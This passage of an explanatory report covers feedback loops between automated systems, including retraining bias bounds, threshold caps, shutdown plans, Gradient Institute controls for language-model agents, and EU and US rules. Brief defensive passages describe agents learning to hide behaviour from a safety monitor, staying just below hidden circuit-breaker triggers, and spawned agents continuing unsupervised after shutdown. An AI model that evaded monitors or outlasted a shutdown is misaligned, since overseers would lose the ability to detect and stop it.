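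For models that retrain, the reference can be a steady supply of data that no model has labelled. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a model whose training data grow in every round by *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model itself. Suppose that training never makes the model's labels more biased than its data by more than an amount *d*. They prove that the total bias then never exceeds:

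*d* × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

If *d* is 1 percentage point and people label a tenth of the new examples, the bias stays below 10 points however often the model retrains. If people label half, it stays below 2 points. Without any human labels, the formula gives no upper limit.

The way a model chooses its labels also matters. Suppose a set of photos shows twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the likelier label labels everyone a nurse, and the next training set has too many nurses. A model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time preserves the original proportions. In experiments with image labelling and text generation, Taori and Hashimoto found that models that behaved more like random samplers were more stable.

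The proof covers a self-loop in which the model doesn't affect which cases arrive and the human labels keep the same pattern forever. It therefore supports fixed references in general but gives no figure for two coupled models. Hospitals would also find it hard to apply, because treatment changes the outcome, and having a person label the record afterwards doesn't undo that. In any organization, human labels cost money, and a fixed standard becomes wrong if the world changes.

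#### Bounds on thresholds

A bound limits how far the loop can go but doesn't change the loop gain. With a cap of 0.90, the detector's setting reaches the cap after ten rounds and would rise further without it. The company then confirms only half as many cases as at the start, and the cap doesn't reverse that decline. The cap is more useful if reaching it also alerts a person.

Google recommends setting a minimum and a maximum for autoscaling and reserving enough capacity to reach the maximum. A price cap in either bookseller's program would have stopped the spiral in the fly book's price.

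The main drawback of a bound is that it can block a justified change. Suppose real problems become rarer, so that only cases above 0.99 qualify. If the reviewer applies this standard, the detector should raise its threshold to 0.96 and flag 400 cases. A cap of 0.90 forces it to flag 1,000, of which only 100 are real problems. The evidence for bounds comes mostly from engineering experience, which shows that they stop runaway growth but not where to set them.

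#### Different adjustment speeds

When two systems adjust at different speeds, the faster one can settle before the slower one adjusts. This works well for the two controllers that each correct 120% of a gap. If the second acts only every other round, the gap goes from 10 to -14, 2.8, -3.9 and 0.8, and keeps shrinking toward zero.

Slowing one system works less well for the detector and reviewer, because their targets conflict. If the reviewer updates its cut-off only every ten rounds, the detector nearly settles between updates, but each update starts it moving again. In the long run, the number of flags falls by about a fifth with every update. Slowing the reviewer therefore gives the company more time to notice the problem, but doesn't solve it.

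According to Google, most autoscalers add servers quickly and remove them slowly, because having too few is more dangerous than having too many. Google also suggests ignoring measurements from new servers until those servers are ready.

Slower adjustment leaves a system out of date for longer. Less frequent retraining made little difference in the Perth hospital simulation, but it would probably matter more in fraud detection, where criminals can change their methods within weeks.

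Reid and colleagues recommend a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, to slow feedback and give people time to respond. The delay would clearly give people time, but it may not slow feedback if the agents keep making decisions while they wait. They would then be acting on old readings, which can make swings grow, as in the worked model. A rule that makes agents decide less often would be safer than one that only delays the effects of their decisions.

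#### Shared error signals

Systems can also avoid correcting the same error twice by sharing information about their corrections. If the first controller sends its correction to the second, the second can correct only the error that will remain, with the same result as taking turns. Google's proposal to count rejected requests as load for Dressy uses the same principle.

Broken servers can cause a related problem for autoscalers. Autoscalers usually average processor use over all servers, so idle broken servers lower the average and the autoscaler starts no new servers. Google suggests that autoscalers instead use the load balancer's measure of capacity, which leaves out broken servers.

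Sharing a signal links the systems in another way, and a wrong signal causes errors in both at once. Confidentiality can also prevent sharing. The best real-world evidence that sharing helps is Microsoft's own estimate of a small gain from sharing its risk score with American Express.

The pricing experiments suggest that sharing more information between competing sellers could help keep prices high. Less coupling between the sellers would probably be better for customers.

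#### Coordinated shutdown

Switching off one system in a loop can push the other to an extreme setting. If the reviewer shuts down and its confirmed share reads as zero, the detector raises its threshold by 0.05 per round, five times as fast as before. If the threshold starts at 0.80, the detector would flag nothing after four rounds. A shutdown plan therefore has to cover both systems. For example, it could hold the detector's threshold at its last approved value whenever the reviewer is off.

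Google recommends emergency shutdown triggers that engineers can coordinate across their load-management tools, and automatic triggers for when those tools are wildly out of control. It also recommends that the off switch for autoscaling be obvious, fast and well documented, and that engineers know how to add servers by hand afterwards. Reid and colleagues add that stopping a language-model agent should also stop any agents it has started, because they might otherwise continue without supervision.

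Whenever a company shuts a system down, it loses the service that the system provided, whether the alarm was real or false. The AWS outage is good evidence that switching off an automatic repair can help, but not that a prepared plan works better than improvisation.

#### One owner for the interaction

Putting one person in charge of the interaction gives that person a reason to compare the two teams' records and the authority to freeze either system, though the appointment alone doesn't change the loop. In the invented company, this person could have made the teams agree on one percentage.

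Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. After a failure, it may be impossible to identify a decisive mistake because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. The responsible person could be a system's owner or whoever approved it.

A single owner can slow down both teams because they would need approval for changes they used to make alone. The owner also has to understand both systems well enough to judge them. No study cited here compares companies with and without such an owner, so the argument for having one relies on reasoning and examples. This remedy is often unavailable when the systems belong to different companies, unless a marketplace or another intermediary can set rules for everyone.

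### The Gradient Institute's controls

The Gradient Institute's report, by Reid and colleagues, offers some possible controls for language-model agents and leaves each organization to choose among them based on its risks and costs.

When one organization governs all the agents, it can apply every control itself. One of the most important is to have agents pass information in fixed fields instead of free text. In the report's example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as a plain sentence, and the booking agent guesses the missing details, so the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form, the empty airport and class fields would have prompted the booking agent to ask for them. Fixed fields mainly prevent errors from passing down a chain, but they also make the agents' exchanges easier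 to record.

Other controls target loops more directly. The organization should compare the final result with the original task, because the result may be wrong even when each agent does its part correctly. Shared files should state their origin, so that agents can tell a checked fact from something another agent invented.

The report also recommends limiting how many decisions one person has to review and putting deliberate errors in the queue to test whether reviewers catch them, so that human supervision doesn't become a formality. It suggests leaving a share of the decisions to people, so that they stay practised and produce data that no agent has made. This resembles a holdout, but its main purpose is to preserve human skill.

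Monitoring can become part of a loop too. If engineers train agents on a safety monitor's scores, the agents may learn to score well by hiding the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping such scores out of training.

When several organizations govern the agents, no one can see or stop the whole system. The report describes a hypothetical insurance or energy market in which many customers use agents to find the cheapest provider. When one company cuts its price slightly, the agents all switch to it at once. The company responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next company, which does the same. Together the agents make the market swing, even though each one finds its customer a good deal.

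For such markets, the report assigns some safeguards to the participants' contract and others to the infrastructure they share. The contract can require participants to report incidents and take part in joint tests. The infrastructure can provide logs that nobody can secretly alter and monitoring for synchronized behaviour across the whole market. *Circuit breakers* can then slow or pause trading automatically. The report recommends keeping the exact triggers secret for breakers that protect a shared resource, so that agents don't learn to stay just below them, though secrecy also makes it harder for honest participants to plan.

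Mandatory rules matter most when the participants profit from the loop. Sellers whose agents keep prices high have little reason to report the loop, so the marketplace has to monitor for it. A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may also be reluctant to do so.

A company can also enter this second situation by accident. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company runs one half of a system it doesn't fully control.

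### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

This wording best fits a self-loop, such as a model that retrains on records its own decisions have changed. The wording is less clear about what a developer would have to do about a loop that runs through another company's system. A fixed rule that moves a threshold every night may not count as learning, in which case Article 15 would not cover the detector's threshold.

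Article 72 comes closer to covering loops between systems. It requires companies that provide high-risk systems to monitor them after release and, where relevant, to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. But whether a company must do this analysis depends on what counts as relevant, and the duty doesn't by itself give the company access to the other system's data.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. These include systems for employment, education and credit assessment. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing association. The National Law Review counts medical devices among such products, so this later date would apply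 to many hospital risk models. Until the rules apply, the two articles mainly show what companies should prepare for.

### US banking guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators published *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance advises banks to assess the risk of their models both individually and in aggregate. Aggregate risk includes the risk from interactions and dependencies among models, and from shared data or assumptions that could make several models wrong at once.

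The guidance also describes keeping an inventory of models as common practice. A bank that has one could complete the first step of the search for loops by adding what each model reads and who can alter it.

Banks don't have to follow the guidance, and supervisors will not criticize them merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

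The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance would normally cover a bank's card-approval model, but it might not cover a simple rule that adjusts the model's cut-off, although the worked example shows that such a rule can drive the loop. It also doesn't cover the merchant's fraud screen, because the merchant is not a bank.

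The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, but they still expect banks to choose suitable controls for these systems themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use these systems.
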